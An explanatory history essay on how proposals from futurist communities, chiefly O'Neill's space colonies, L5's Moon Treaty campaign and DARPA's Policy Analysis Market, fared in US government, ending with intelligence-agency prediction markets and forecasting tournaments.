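# How proposals from fringe futurist communities gained or lost traction in government

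## Who were the futurists, and what counts as traction in government?

Since the 1960s, a handful of small, mostly American communities have formed around technologies that did not yet exist, such as cities in orbit, factories that position single molecules, the revival of the frozen dead, and machines more intelligent than people. Their members included physicists, programmers, science-fiction readers and many libertarians. Some wanted nothing from the state, but others lobbied, testified and applied for grants, and over five decades public bodies took up part of what they proposed. The US government has spent billions on nanotechnology, but not on the molecular factories that made the word popular. The Pentagon paid for a betting market on world events and cancelled it in 2003, a day after senators denounced it. Several governments now employ people to study whether advanced AI could cause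 a catastrophe, but cryonics has never had a public programme.

### Five overlapping communities

The first of these movements was cryonics, the storage of legally dead people at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, made the case for it in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), and societies formed to act on his proposal. In January 1967 one of them, the Cryonics Society of California, froze a retired psychology professor named James Bedford, as the historian Patrick McCray recounts in *California Dreamin'*.

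The L5 Society followed in August 1975. Its founders, Keith and Carolyn Henson, ran a small electronics firm in Tucson, Arizona, and wanted to see thousands of people living in rotating habitats in space. The name refers to a point in the Moon's orbit where a habitat would stay in place with little steering. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to promote what Drexler came to call molecular manufacturing, in which machines build products by placing molecules under programmed control, and to prepare for the dangers of such machines. The Extropians gathered around the magazine *Extropy* from 1988 and later around an e-mail list. They held that people should use technology to escape ageing and the limits of body and mind, with as little government as possible. The Singularity Institute came last. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to build an AI more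 intelligent than any human, but he soon turned to the problem of keeping such a machine from doing harm, which he debated with a small audience on mailing lists such as SL4.

These groups shared some members. Drexler worked as a research assistant to Gerard O'Neill, the Princeton physicist behind the space-colony idea, and served on the L5 Society's board; Peterson was active in L5 for years. When the couple launched Foresight, they recruited first among space enthusiasts. Gerald Feinberg, a Columbia physicist, and Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer at MIT, both advocated cryonics and, according to McCray, served on Foresight's board. According to the Foresight Institute's own history, the first post on its blog, in May 2000, announced Yudkowsky's essay "Coding a Transhuman AI". The economist Robin Hanson, whose work lay behind the Pentagon's betting market, had set out the idea in the Extropians'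 magazine.

Futurist groups with members in common also shared readers, donors and a reputation. Drexler gave cryonics a chapter in *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book that made his name, because molecular machines might one day repair frozen tissue. Cryonicists were delighted, but McCray notes that their enthusiasm won Drexler no converts among academic scientists, though this doesn't show that it lost him any.

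### Visioneers and the boundary of science

McCray calls people like O'Neill and Drexler "visioneers", a blend of "visionary" and "engineer". A visioneer is a trained scientist or engineer who designs a speculative future in technical detail, then builds a public movement around it while seeking money and press. Visioneers differed from the paid futurologists of the 1970s because they did calculations and because most of them worked outside the grant system, on gifts from entrepreneurs and small foundations. McCray notes that they asked whether something was possible and cared much less whether anyone needed it or could make it profitable. An agency with a budget to defend starts from need and cost, so an advocate could win the technical argument and still get nothing from the agency.

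Scientists turned such people away through what the sociologist Thomas Gieryn in 1983 called "boundary work", the ways they separate science from what they reject as non-science. He argued that scientists draw this boundary differently depending on their purpose. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall described science one way to distinguish it from religion and another way to distinguish it from practical mechanics. Edinburgh's anatomists excluded phrenologists by holding them to a standard that suited that purpose. Gieryn found that scientists drew such boundaries to extend their authority into new areas, expel rivals who claimed to be doing science, and resist outside control.

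A refusal on these grounds need not be unfair, because some of what scientists exclude is false. The concept only directs attention to what the excluders had at stake. People within the movement also seem to have distanced themselves from those they considered further out. O'Neill kept his distance from Timothy Leary, the LSD advocate, who had taken up space migration after leaving prison, and in a 1984 interview he referred to the Hensons as "those people in Arizona". Keith Henson complained in the society's magazine about "groupies" who gave the cause a bad name with officials.

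### What counts as traction

Traction means uptake by a public body, and it comes in degrees. The ladder below ranks them by how much the body commits.

| Rung | What the public body does |
|---|---|
| Hearing | Lets an advocate speak on the record |
| Study | Pays for an assessment of the idea |
| Grant | Pays an outsider to work on the idea for a fixed time |
| Programme | Gives the idea a budget, a manager and several contractors |
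| Standing office | Employs staff whose work carries on from year to year |
| Law or rule | Binds people and firms outside the government |

Traction depends on what a government adopts as well as how far a proposal gets. A government can adopt a word, a method or a claim without adopting the others. Washington adopted the word "nanotechnology" without the claim that molecular machines could build almost anything. When the Pentagon funded its betting market, it adopted a method without the Extropians' politics. An office that studies the risks of AI may or may not accept the claim that AI could end humanity. Anyone who tracks only the word will overrate the futurists' influence. McCray thinks laboratories would be doing nanoscale research today without Drexler, though perhaps under another name and in a more scattered way.

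Most ideas enter an American research agency through a single programme manager, who decides that a question deserves money, writes a call for proposals, chooses among the replies with the help of reviewers, and checks the work as it goes. The manager's budget comes from a request that the agency negotiates with the White House each year and the president sends to Congress. An authorisation bill permits the spending, but only an appropriations bill provides the money, as Harry Law explains in *Where's My Orbital Habitat?*, a history of NASA's colony study. Research agencies seldom operate what they develop, so a programme also needs a transition partner, an operating agency that agrees to take over the product. Without one, even a successful project tends to end with its contract.

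### Space colonies on the ladder

O'Neill's colonies went through much of this in about five years. In 1969 he asked his best first-year physics students whether a planet's surface was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. Their calculations suggested that a rotating shell several miles across, with soil and air inside, could be built from ordinary materials. Journals rejected his article for years. In May 1974 he presented the scheme at a small Princeton conference attended by three NASA officials. Most of the material would come from the Moon, where gravity is weak, and a long electromagnetic launcher called a mass driver would throw it into space. O'Neill estimated that a first colony for about 10,000 people would cost $31 billion and thought people could be living in space within fifteen to twenty years. *The New York Times* reported the conference on its front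 page.

The fullest account of what followed is Michaud's *Reaching for the High Frontier* (1986). Michaud was not a neutral observer, since an editor's note to his article *The Beginnings of the New Space Movement* (1985), in the L5 Society's magazine, lists him as member number 48. According to Michaud, O'Neill received a grant before any hearing took place. Robert Freitag, who ran NASA's advanced programmes, found $25,000 for six months' work after O'Neill briefed officials in late 1974. Freitag was sympathetic, and there was apparently no open competition for the money. O'Neill testified to a House subcommittee in July 1975 and to a Senate subcommittee the following January. At the House hearing, the astronomer Carl Sagan said the engineering was sound as far as he could tell.

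In the summer of 1975, NASA's Ames Research Center in California paid for a ten-week study of space colony design, with 19 professors, six students and three volunteers. Its members found no insurmountable obstacle to living in space. They estimated that a colony would cost $100 billion, three times O'Neill's figure for his first colony and about four times what Apollo had cost. Two more summer studies followed in 1976 and 1977.

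By then the proposal's purpose had changed. Oil prices had quadrupled in 1973, and in December 1975 O'Neill argued in *Science* that workers in orbit could use lunar material to build solar power satellites, which would beam electricity to Earth. Jesco von Puttkamer, a NASA planner, believed he had prompted the idea by suggesting that the colonists build something other than colonies, but O'Neill remembered getting it from a briefing by Peter Glaser, the satellite's inventor. This was reframing, which means presenting an idea under a new name, purpose or scope, usually without its most contested claim. O'Neill asked the Senate subcommittee for no more than $1 million over the next year, and only for research on building the satellites from lunar material, according to the transcript in the U.S. Senate's *SPS Hearings, 94th Congress January 1976* (1976).

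In October 1977 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* showed millions of viewers the proposed space colonies, which would rotate and have farmland and rowing boats inside. William Proxmire, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee in charge of NASA's appropriations, wrote to CBS that the programme was the best argument yet for cutting the agency to the bone. He promised "not a penny for this nutty fantasy" in Law's version and "not one cent" in Michaud's. When the budget came up, he moved to strike every mention of "space industrialization", a blander name for the colony work that covered a request of about $5 million for follow-up design. The committee agreed.

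Proxmire's influence is open to argument. Law holds that NASA was content to lose the work because its managers had learned to sacrifice speculative studies to protect the space shuttle, and many of them found the colonies embarrassing. Michaud's witnesses also blamed the Carter administration and O'Neill's impatience with officials. The administration, which took office in January 1977, had little interest in large space projects and had already squeezed NASA's planning money. The $5 million request fits Law's reading if NASA included it as something to trade away, but it could equally mean that part of the agency still wanted the work. In Congress, one senator's bill for a National Science Foundation study won authorisation but no appropriation. NASA ended its support on 30 September 1979, and O'Neill continued with private donations through his own institute.

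Solar power satellites gained more traction in government than space colonies did. NASA and the Department of Energy ran a joint study programme on the satellites from 1977 to 1980, and Proxmire told a constituent that his objection was to the colonies.

### The Moon Treaty

While O'Neill was losing his grant, the L5 Society was fighting a treaty drafted at the United Nations that declared the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and called for an international regime to govern mining once it became feasible. The State Department argued that the treaty fixed no rules in advance and that the phrase meant only what the treaty said it meant, according to a Multinational Monitor (1980) article critical of the society. Opponents replied that the phrase already had a practical meaning from the parallel talks on seabed mining, where poorer countries wanted a share of the proceeds, and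 that no firm would invest on those terms. Keith Henson, one of the would-be space settlers, also complained that the draft ignored the civil rights of people living in space and allowed searches without a warrant.

The society hired Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who was already lobbying against the seabed rules and who, according to Multinational Monitor, had represented the Kennecott Copper Corporation. In September 1979 he testified for L5 to the same House subcommittee that had heard O'Neill. Drexler and Peterson briefed staff in congressional offices. Ratiner also gave the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a draft letter, and in November the committee's two senior members, Frank Church and Jacob Javits, urged the Secretary of State not to sign the treaty. President Carter ordered a review. At a Senate hearing in July 1980, the State Department's legal adviser conceded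 that the United States would not sign that year, and it never has.

*Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), an L5 News article written by Ratiner's own office, told readers that anyone in Washington would give L5 all the credit. But aerospace companies were fighting the treaty too, and United Technologies was running newspaper advertisements across the country that accused it of "socializing the moon", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space*. Michaud, an L5 member with reason to be generous to the society, concludes that Congress acted mainly to protect seabed mining. He quotes another L5 veteran, Thomas Heppenheimer, who called the society "the tail on a very large dog". The connection did help Ratiner, who could say he spoke for citizens acting on principle with no money at stake. But the senators opposed the treaty without adopting L5's reason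 for opposing it. At the 1980 hearing, NASA's administrator said that mining the Moon was technically feasible but far too expensive, and described his attitude to the treaty as "massive indifference".

A second campaign shows how much the mining interests' support had mattered. In January 1980 the Carter administration dropped the solar power satellites from its budget, and L5 tried to save $5.5 million for further studies. Ratiner and Drexler helped again, and L5 now also had a telephone tree of 500 to 700 volunteers. But this time the energy companies and the Energy Department's fusion researchers opposed L5, according to George Hazelrigg, an engineer who had analysed the satellites in detail. The authorising committees approved the money, but it did not get past a House appropriations subcommittee.

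The L5 Society kept growing, to 9,500 members by 1984 in Michaud's count, though McCray says it never passed about 5,000. It talked less and less about space colonies. With that experience in mind, Drexler and Peterson wanted Foresight, which they started in 1986, to deal in ideas rather than become another mass movement, according to James Bennett, a space entrepreneur who helped them.

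## Why did the Pentagon fund a betting market on world events and then cancel it in a day?

Foresight printed one such idea in its newsletter in October 1990. In "Market-Based Foresight," Robin Hanson, a research programmer at NASA's Ames Research Center, argued for letting people bet on disputed questions so that everyone else could read the odds as a summary of informed opinion. That August he had taken a paper called "Could Gambling Save Science?" to a conference on gambling, and the Extropians' magazine carried his "Idea Futures: Encouraging an Honest Consensus" in the winter of 1992, according to his publication list. Idea futures was his early name for what economists now call prediction markets. The argument for them is that people who stake money on an opinion have a reason to be honest about how sure they are, and people who know nothing have a reason to stay out. Outsiders with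 unfashionable views can also profit from being right, whatever the credentials of those who bet against them.

Hanson was also a consultant to Xanadu, a company designing a system for publishing linked documents. In 1990 he was a principal architect of a betting market inside the firm, which the Foresight Institute's profile *Robin D Hanson* calls the first such market in any company. The Foresight Institute dates a later web version to 1994, while a blogger who had played it credits the Extropians and remembers the year as 1995 in the post *Idea Futures meme spreads*. Players traded with play money on the site, which was first called Idea Futures and later the Foresight Exchange. One claim, on whether there would be a human clone before 2005, required the clone to live to the age of one, and such details could change what a sensible bet was.

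Hanson then took a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology under the economist John Ledyard, the founder of Net Exchange, a small firm that built markets for trading packages of goods. *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* is Hanson's account of what happened next. It is the fullest available, though he worked on the project and believes that senators misrepresented it. By his account, Michael Foster, who ran the quantum computing programme at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, in 2000 to pay for work on prediction markets. DARPA issued its call for proposals in May 2001 under the title "Electronic Market-Based Decision Support", which did not suggest gambling or any link to the Extropians. Markets had already done well at forecasting elections, printer sales and film receipts, and DARPA wanted to know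 if they would work on defence questions.

By December 2001 two firms had won small-business grants. Neoteric Technologies was working with professors at the University of Iowa, and Net Exchange with Hanson and David Porter of George Mason University. Each firm was to get $100,000 for six months, after which DARPA planned to give one of them $750,000 for two more years. More money became available, and in the fall of 2002 both advanced to the second phase. DARPA then asked for related research under the name FutureMAP, short for Futures Markets Applied to Prediction, and in the summer of 2003 it awarded $100,000 each to half a dozen more teams.

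The project had reached the programme stage but had no transition partner, meaning an agency to take it over. The Net Exchange team had considered running markets inside government agencies, but agencies faced legal problems in paying each other based on the outcome of a bet, and no single agency was keen to collaborate. So the team planned a market that the public could join.

### How a price becomes a probability

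DARPA described the market's basic mechanism to Congress in a report of 20 May 2003, which Roll Call quoted two months later in *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD's Terrorism Futures Market* (2003). For each event, the market issues one contract that pays $1 if the event happens and another that pays $1 if it doesn't.

If the first contract trades at 30 cents, traders who think the event has a 40% chance have reason to buy, because they expect to collect 40 cents on average. Their buying pushes up the price until nobody with money to bet still thinks the contract is cheap. The price is then a rough average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much each will risk. It is a good estimate of the probability only if some of the traders know something about the event and the stakes are worth their time.

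A contract can also cover two events at once, and these combinations interested the designers most. The economist Robert Looney of the Naval Postgraduate School reproduced an illustration from the project's website. In it, as Looney (2004) shows in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, traders bet on whether the Jordanian monarchy would fall and whether Iraq's regime would survive a month of war:

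| | Iraqi regime survives | Iraqi regime falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordanian monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordanian monarchy stands | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Of the 50 cents that traders put on the Iraqi regime surviving, 30 cents covers cases in which the Jordanian monarchy falls. These traders therefore put the chance of an overthrow in Jordan at 60% if the Iraqi regime survived and, by the same calculation, at 10% if it fell. An official could use such prices to estimate how a decision, such as moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia, would affect stability there and in neighboring countries. But if traders expected the troops to leave only if the country was already calm, the price would make withdrawal look better than it was.

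### The market and its shortage of traders

Net Exchange's president, Charles Polk, named the project the Policy Analysis Market. It was meant to cover the world, but the Economist Intelligence Unit, the research firm that was to judge what had happened in each country, charged so much that the team cut the list to eight countries: Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country in each quarter, traders would predict military activity, political instability, economic growth, American military activity and American financial involvement. They would also bet on world trade, the size of the US economy, American military casualties and Western deaths and injuries from terrorism. That made about a hundred basic markets, not counting combinations of them.

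At the end of the first phase, the team tested a complex version on a dozen students, who traded for real money over a few days. They made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". There were so many possible contracts that a trader who wanted a particular combination seldom found anyone to take the other side.

Hanson's way round this was an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to buy or sell any contract at a price it works out from past trades. He called the method a market scoring rule. Let q_i be the number of $1 contracts that traders hold on outcome i. The program keeps a running total,

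C = b ln(sum of exp(q_i/b)),

and charges each trader the amount by which the trade raises C. The sponsor chooses b, a sum of money that sets how hard it is to move the price. The price of outcome i at any moment is exp(q_i/b) divided by the sum of those terms for all the outcomes, so the prices always add up to $1, as probabilities add up to 100%.

In a market with two outcomes and b set at $100, both contracts cost 50 cents before anyone trades. A trader who thinks the first outcome has a 60% chance buys until its price reaches 60 cents, which takes 40.55 contracts, because exp(0.4055) is 1.5 and 1.5/(1.5 + 1) is 0.6. The purchase raises C from 100 × ln 2 to 100 × ln 2.5, and the trader pays the difference, $22.31. If the outcome happens, the trader collects $40.55, a profit of about $18. Otherwise the trader loses the $22.31. At a 60% chance, the expected gain is about $2. Buying more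 would reduce it, since each further contract costs over 60 cents. The trader therefore does best by moving the price to match his or her own estimate.

The sponsor pays for this. At worst, traders push the price of the correct outcome almost to $1, and the sponsor loses b × ln 2, or $69.31, however many contracts they buy. With n outcomes, the most it can lose is b × ln n, which grows slowly enough to make markets on combinations affordable. A hundred yes-or-no questions have 2^100 joint outcomes, a 31-digit number, but the sponsor of a single market on all of them risks only $6,931, the same as for a hundred separate markets.

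The team then compared two new ways of trading combinations with traditional ones in laboratory tests. Six traders had five minutes to set the 255 independent prices that eight yes-or-no questions generate, and the market maker gave the most accurate results. The team spent most of its second-phase money building a version that could handle more traders. It had budgeted $50,000 to subsidise them, so it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

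### 28 and 29 July 2003

In 2002, DARPA put FutureMAP into its new Information Awareness Office, run by John Poindexter, a retired admiral. Poindexter had been President Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, when officials sold arms to Iran and secretly passed the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. A jury convicted him of lying to Congress, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. The office's main project, Total Information Awareness, aimed to find terrorists by searching commercial databases that held information on millions of Americans.

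Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, had been fighting that project for months. Early in 2003 he got a law passed that barred the Pentagon from deploying the technology without congressional approval. By July the Senate's defence spending bill gave Poindexter's office nothing. The House bill still funded it, and negotiators from the two chambers had to settle the difference. The Senate's cuts included FutureMAP because it was part of Poindexter's office.

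Wyden and Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, were also running a small joint campaign against government waste. Wyden had asked DARPA for details of its research, including the market, and told reporters that he never got a reply. The two senators then spent a couple of weeks reading the website and held a press conference on Monday 28 July. In the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Dorgan holds up the site's sample contracts, which included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of the king of Jordan and a North Korean missile attack. He asked how Americans would feel if another country ran a betting parlour on the death of one of their politicians. Wyden argued that terrorists could bet on their own plans, for profit or to mislead American intelligence. He said DARPA had spent about $600,000 on the market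 and wanted $8 million for FutureMAP over the next two years.

In a letter to Poindexter that day, the senators criticized a question from DARPA's report to Congress, which asked whether terrorists would attack Israel with biological weapons in the next year. They wrote that it should be answered by intelligence officers, "not by putting the question to individuals betting on an Internet website", according to the senators' release, reproduced in *DARPA's FutureMAP* (Wolf, 2003). Dorgan repeated the criticism on the Senate floor.

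According to Hanson's archive, DARPA said nothing in the day between the press conference and the cancellation, but this is wrong. The Los Angeles Times, in *Trading on the Future of Terror* (2003), quoted a DARPA statement that markets are good at gathering scattered information and "often better than expert opinions". The statement also raised two serious doubts: traders might drop out once the government started using their prices to prevent the events they were betting on, and enemies might manipulate the market. DARPA was defending the idea as a question for research more than it was defending the project. Dorgan said that DARPA took the page down a couple of hours after the press conference.

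On Tuesday morning Republicans joined the opposition. Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, asked the chairmen of the Appropriations and Armed Services Committees to make sure no money reached the market. One of them, John Warner, telephoned DARPA's director, Tony Tether, and then told a hearing that the Pentagon had agreed to end it (Mark, 2003, *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*). At another hearing Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said he had learned of the market from that morning's newspaper on the way there. According to The Washington Times (2003), he told the senators, "I share your shock at this kind of program." In a DARPA release, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), Tether said that continuing did not make sense given the "recent concerns".

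Poindexter resigned within days and left DARPA at the end of August. By Hanson's account, all research in the Information Awareness Office ended two months after the market's cancellation.

### What brought it down

Hanson blames the senators, who he says "falsely" claimed that people would bet on individual terrorist attacks, and some evidence supports him. Wyden told reporters that he was relying "on the Web site alone" and had not discussed the programme with DARPA. Looney also thought contracts on attacks or assassinations were unlikely ever to appear, since most of the planned markets covered subjects such as growth in Saudi Arabia's non-oil economy. Hanson describes the Arafat and North Korea items as colourful examples that Polk put in a faint background picture.

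The senators had other evidence besides that picture. DARPA had explained the idea to Congress using the example of a contract that paid out "if an attack takes place". The website used the fall of Jordan's monarchy to teach visitors how combined bets worked. Dorgan complained on 29 July that people could bet on how many American soldiers would die, and Hanson's list of planned markets includes American military casualties. Dorgan also pointed out that soldiers were being killed in Iraq every day.

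The website also made the market look bigger and more open than the team intended. Wolf copied its instructions, which were to accept the terms, choose a user name and deposit money. According to the site, trading would start on 1 October with up to 1,000 people, and by January the limit would rise to at least 10,000. Hanson says that by July the real plan, which the site did not mention, was to start in September with a hundred testers, each with $100 from the project, and to admit the public in January.

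The article *A Good Idea Killed by Bad PR* argued that few people would have objected if the Pentagon had pitched the market as an index of political instability. That is plausible for most of the contracts, since Neoteric was already running a play-money market on the US government's terrorist threat level and the senators did not bring it up. But the design also included casualty markets, and better public relations could only have made those harder to find.

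The quarrel over Total Information Awareness explains why hostile senators were reading the website at all. Reporters had covered the betting market months earlier without causing any trouble. The list *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market* includes a television interview titled "Trading war futures" on 14 March 2003 and, three days later, a trade weekly's story headed "Project Seeks Terror Clues in Marts". In July Wyden needed an example that would get his cuts through the negotiations with the House. On the day the market was cancelled, his office said in *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003) that the cancellation should be another step towards closing the whole surveillance programme. "The issue wasn't Poindexter," Dorgan said in August, according to *Senators Want Poindexter's Shop Closed* (2003), and he blamed "preposterous ideas" that threatened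 privacy. A market with voluntary traders threatened nobody's privacy, so at least that part of the complaint applied to other projects in Poindexter's office.

Without the quarrel over surveillance, the market might have gone unnoticed for longer, but it might still have been cancelled once people noticed it. Frist and Pat Roberts, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, attacked the market itself, and both belonged to the president's party.

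Nobody with any power spoke up for the market. Foster, who had started the programme, was a research manager, and no intelligence agency was waiting for the results. The market's website had a chart that ranked markets above analysts' reports for predicting hostilities, which is unlikely to have pleased the CIA. Senators told the Associated Press that they had only vague information about FutureMAP, whose $3 million request for the coming year had attracted little attention in a DARPA budget of $3 billion. Wolfowitz gave up the programme while praising DARPA. Cancelling meant writing off less than $1 million, and the Pentagon had good reason to want the story over. I think these circumstances explain the speed of the cancellation better than the market's design does.

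Tether's technical doubts look like a justification after the fact, since DARPA had listed the same doubts on Monday as questions for research, but they were reasonable. Looney thought that DARPA relied too heavily on the theory that prices absorb information efficiently. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors quickly singled out Morton Thiokol, the firm that had made the faulty part. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, shares in Thiokol's new owner fell by about as much, although suspicion soon turned to foam from a tank that Lockheed Martin had made. Looney expected a market to do well on broad economic and political trends and worse on terrorist attacks, where traders have little hard information and tend to follow each other. He suggested a closed market for government analysts, and intelligence agencies later funded forecasting of that general kind.

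With stakes of a few tens of dollars, nobody could raise much money through the market, which answered Wyden's fear that al-Qaeda would use it to finance itself. But stakes that small also gave a person with valuable secrets little reason to trade.

Hanson's futurist ties seem to have played no part. Neither senator mentioned Hanson or the Extropians at the press conference on 28 July or at the one the next day, which the Federal Document Clearing House transcribed as *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon* (2003). Dorgan didn't mention them in his floor speech, *DARPA and the Futures Market* (2003), either, and on 29 July he said, "I'd like to know who thought it up." Wyden called DARPA's thinking a "fantasy land" without referring to Hanson's background. The connection was easy to find, since the blogger who remembered the Extropians' game wrote about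 it that same week. But in the headlines on the press coverage list, it appears only after the cancellation. U.S. News ran "Chief economist at Starfleet Command" on 30 July, and on 5 August The Register, a British technology site, promised to introduce readers to "the 'transhumanists' behind the Pentagon terror casino".

### Did better-informed journalists like the market more?

Defenders of the market began publishing as soon as it was cancelled. The libertarian magazine Reason ran Bailey (2003), *Betting On Terror*, on 30 July, and the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz defended the market in The Washington Post the next day. Dorgan replied in a letter, *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market* (2003), that the market invited manipulation by people who wanted to win their bets.

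Hanson thought the change in tone was evidence, and in 2005 he tried to measure it. Independent raters scored 396 pieces of media coverage on a seven-point scale of how favourable they were to the market. Hanson then compared the scores with six signs that a journalist was well informed: the piece mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge, appeared later after the controversy began, was longer, was news rather than opinion, and ran in a publication that was more prestigious or that appeared less often. Each sign was associated with more favourable coverage. In his abstract, which the blog post *terrorism futures* reprints, he combined the results to predict that a 2,000-word news story in a prestigious monthly, published a hundred days after the controversy and mentioning an insider, would be solidly favourable. Hanson concluded that policy had followed the uninformed side.

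The economics site Econlib (2005) welcomed the study, but some of its readers did not. One of them, Bob Knaus, suggested that "it takes time to develop a rationale for a bad idea", which would produce the same pattern. The six signs may also measure things other than knowledge. The insiders whom journalists could quote were mostly people who had worked on the market. And after the Pentagon cancelled it, a writer who agreed with the decision had much less reason to write 2,000 words about it months later than one who disagreed. The study shows that slower, longer coverage was more favorable, but Hanson would have needed some test of what the writers knew to show that their knowledge was the reason.

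Another commenter, dsquared, doubted that there had been a working project to defend. The commenter wrote that the website was five plain pages with no sign of who would hold the money, settle disputes or deal with the regulators. Hanson replied that the team had tested prototype software in the laboratory and was a month from starting with its first hundred users. A third reader, Tony Vila, wrote that even with a finished market and a friendly press, officials who distrusted the market could have ignored its prices, which were only advice.

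## What happened to crowd forecasting and prediction markets in government after 2003?

Vila's guess was close to what happened inside the intelligence agencies. They ran their own prediction market for ten years without a scandal, but the people who wrote intelligence reports hardly used its prices. Outside government, private exchanges brought back real-money betting on world events, and in December 2026 a federal regulator was still deciding which of those bets to allow.

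### A market that paid in points

In 2010 an office under the Director of National Intelligence opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network. The office worked with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds speculative research for the spy agencies as DARPA does for the Pentagon. Only government analysts could trade, and they traded in points so that nobody had a financial interest in a coup or a missile test. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the market, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. Several hundred people forecast regularly.

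In 2003, senators objected to the money, the public website and the subject matter. The new market involved no money and was closed to the public, but its subjects were as grim as before. A typical question would have been whether two armed groups would clash before a certain date, with a clash defined as one that killed at least 100 people in a week. David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, considers the market a close approximation of the closed one that Looney proposed after the 2003 cancellation. The designs match, but that doesn't show that the founders were following Looney or trying to avoid objections like Senator Dorgan's. Letting analysts with secret information bet money would have been a conflict of interest even without the 2003 controversy.

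IARPA also ran a forecasting tournament from 2010 to 2015 called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), started by Jason Matheny, who later became IARPA's director. Several research teams competed to find the best way to combine many people's judgements. They mostly used prediction polls, in which people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. Polls need no trading, so they avoid the trouble Hanson's students had finding someone to take the other side of a bet.

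The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. Its forecasters were volunteers from the general public. The project trained them to watch for common biases and to start from base rates, meaning how often events of that kind happen. It also put them in teams, which improved their accuracy, and gave more weight to forecasts from the people with the best records, whom it called superforecasters.

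The team's formulas also did more than average the forecasts. One that members of the team published in 2014 turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds, raises it to a power a and converts the result back to a probability. Suppose three people put an event at 60%, 70% and 80%. Their odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4, and the geometric mean is 2.41, or 71%. If a is 2, the odds become 5.81 and the forecast rises to 85%. This adjustment can help because each person probably knows something the others don't. If they all lean the same way on partly separate evidence, their combined evidence is stronger than any one of them thinks. If they all read the same newspaper, the adjustment is a mistake, so the team had to estimate a from past questions.

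Samotin and colleagues report that ACE's forecasts beat those of the classified market. For this they rely on the book Tetlock wrote about the project with the journalist Dan Gardner.

### Was the classified market more accurate than the reports?

Samotin and colleagues also say that the classified market beat traditional intelligence reports, citing a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner, which has a serious critic.

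Stastny and Lehner took 41 reports from 2012 to 2014, each agreed on by several agencies, and turned statements in them into 99 questions for the market. The reports rarely gave numbers and instead used phrases such as "we assess with moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market's probability was 30 percentage points away from what happened, and the reports' implied probability was 42 points away. The market had newer information, because its questions went up 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But when the analysts adjusted the reports' forecasts for later events, those forecasts were still 39 points off, and the market's lead was no bigger on the questions with the longest delays.

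Neither method looked impressive. Of the 15 events that the market put at between 60% and 80%, only four happened.

Mandel (2019) made the objection in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is…*, a commentary on the study. Each of the five readers had to give a personal forecast on a question before reading the report and estimating what it implied. Mandel doubted that anyone could then put that first opinion aside. In the study's own data, there was a large correlation (0.52) between the readers' personal forecasts and their readings of the reports. The study may therefore have compared the market with the readers' own opinions as much as with the reports.

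Mandel then scored everyone with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25.

| Forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Report's forecast, as the readers understood it | 0.252 |
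| Report's forecast, adjusted for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecast after reading the report | 0.150 |

Five analysts working alone had matched the crowd. After reading the reports they did slightly better than the crowd, though that difference could be chance. Stastny and Lehner measured the average distance between forecast and outcome, and on that measure the market still did better, with an error of 30 points against 37 for the analysts' first forecasts. Mandel's test is fairer, because Stastny and Lehner's measure rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely gets the lowest expected error by saying 100%.

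He also pointed out that the market's traders chose which questions to answer and when, while analysts wrote reports on topics their managers assigned. He thought the existing evidence neither established nor ruled out an advantage for the market, and he wanted the agencies to give the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way.

The objection weakens the claim that crowds beat experts more than it weakens the practical case for the market, because the market gave officials a number, while the reports left them to work out the odds themselves. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their estimates from the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. Overall, the readers' estimates were no more accurate than always answering 50%. The people who wrote the reports may have known much more than that, but they did not get it across to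 the readers.

### Why analysts didn't use it

Intelligence reports rarely cited the crowd forecasts. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that the market's output appeared in 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports over the years it ran. They found nobody who knew of any attempt to put the results of ACE's polls into a report, although the agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training course.

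Like DARPA's market before it, the market also lacked an agency that would take it over permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took it on at first and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside the agency's research mission. The funding expired in 2020. The programme had lasted ten years without becoming a standing office.

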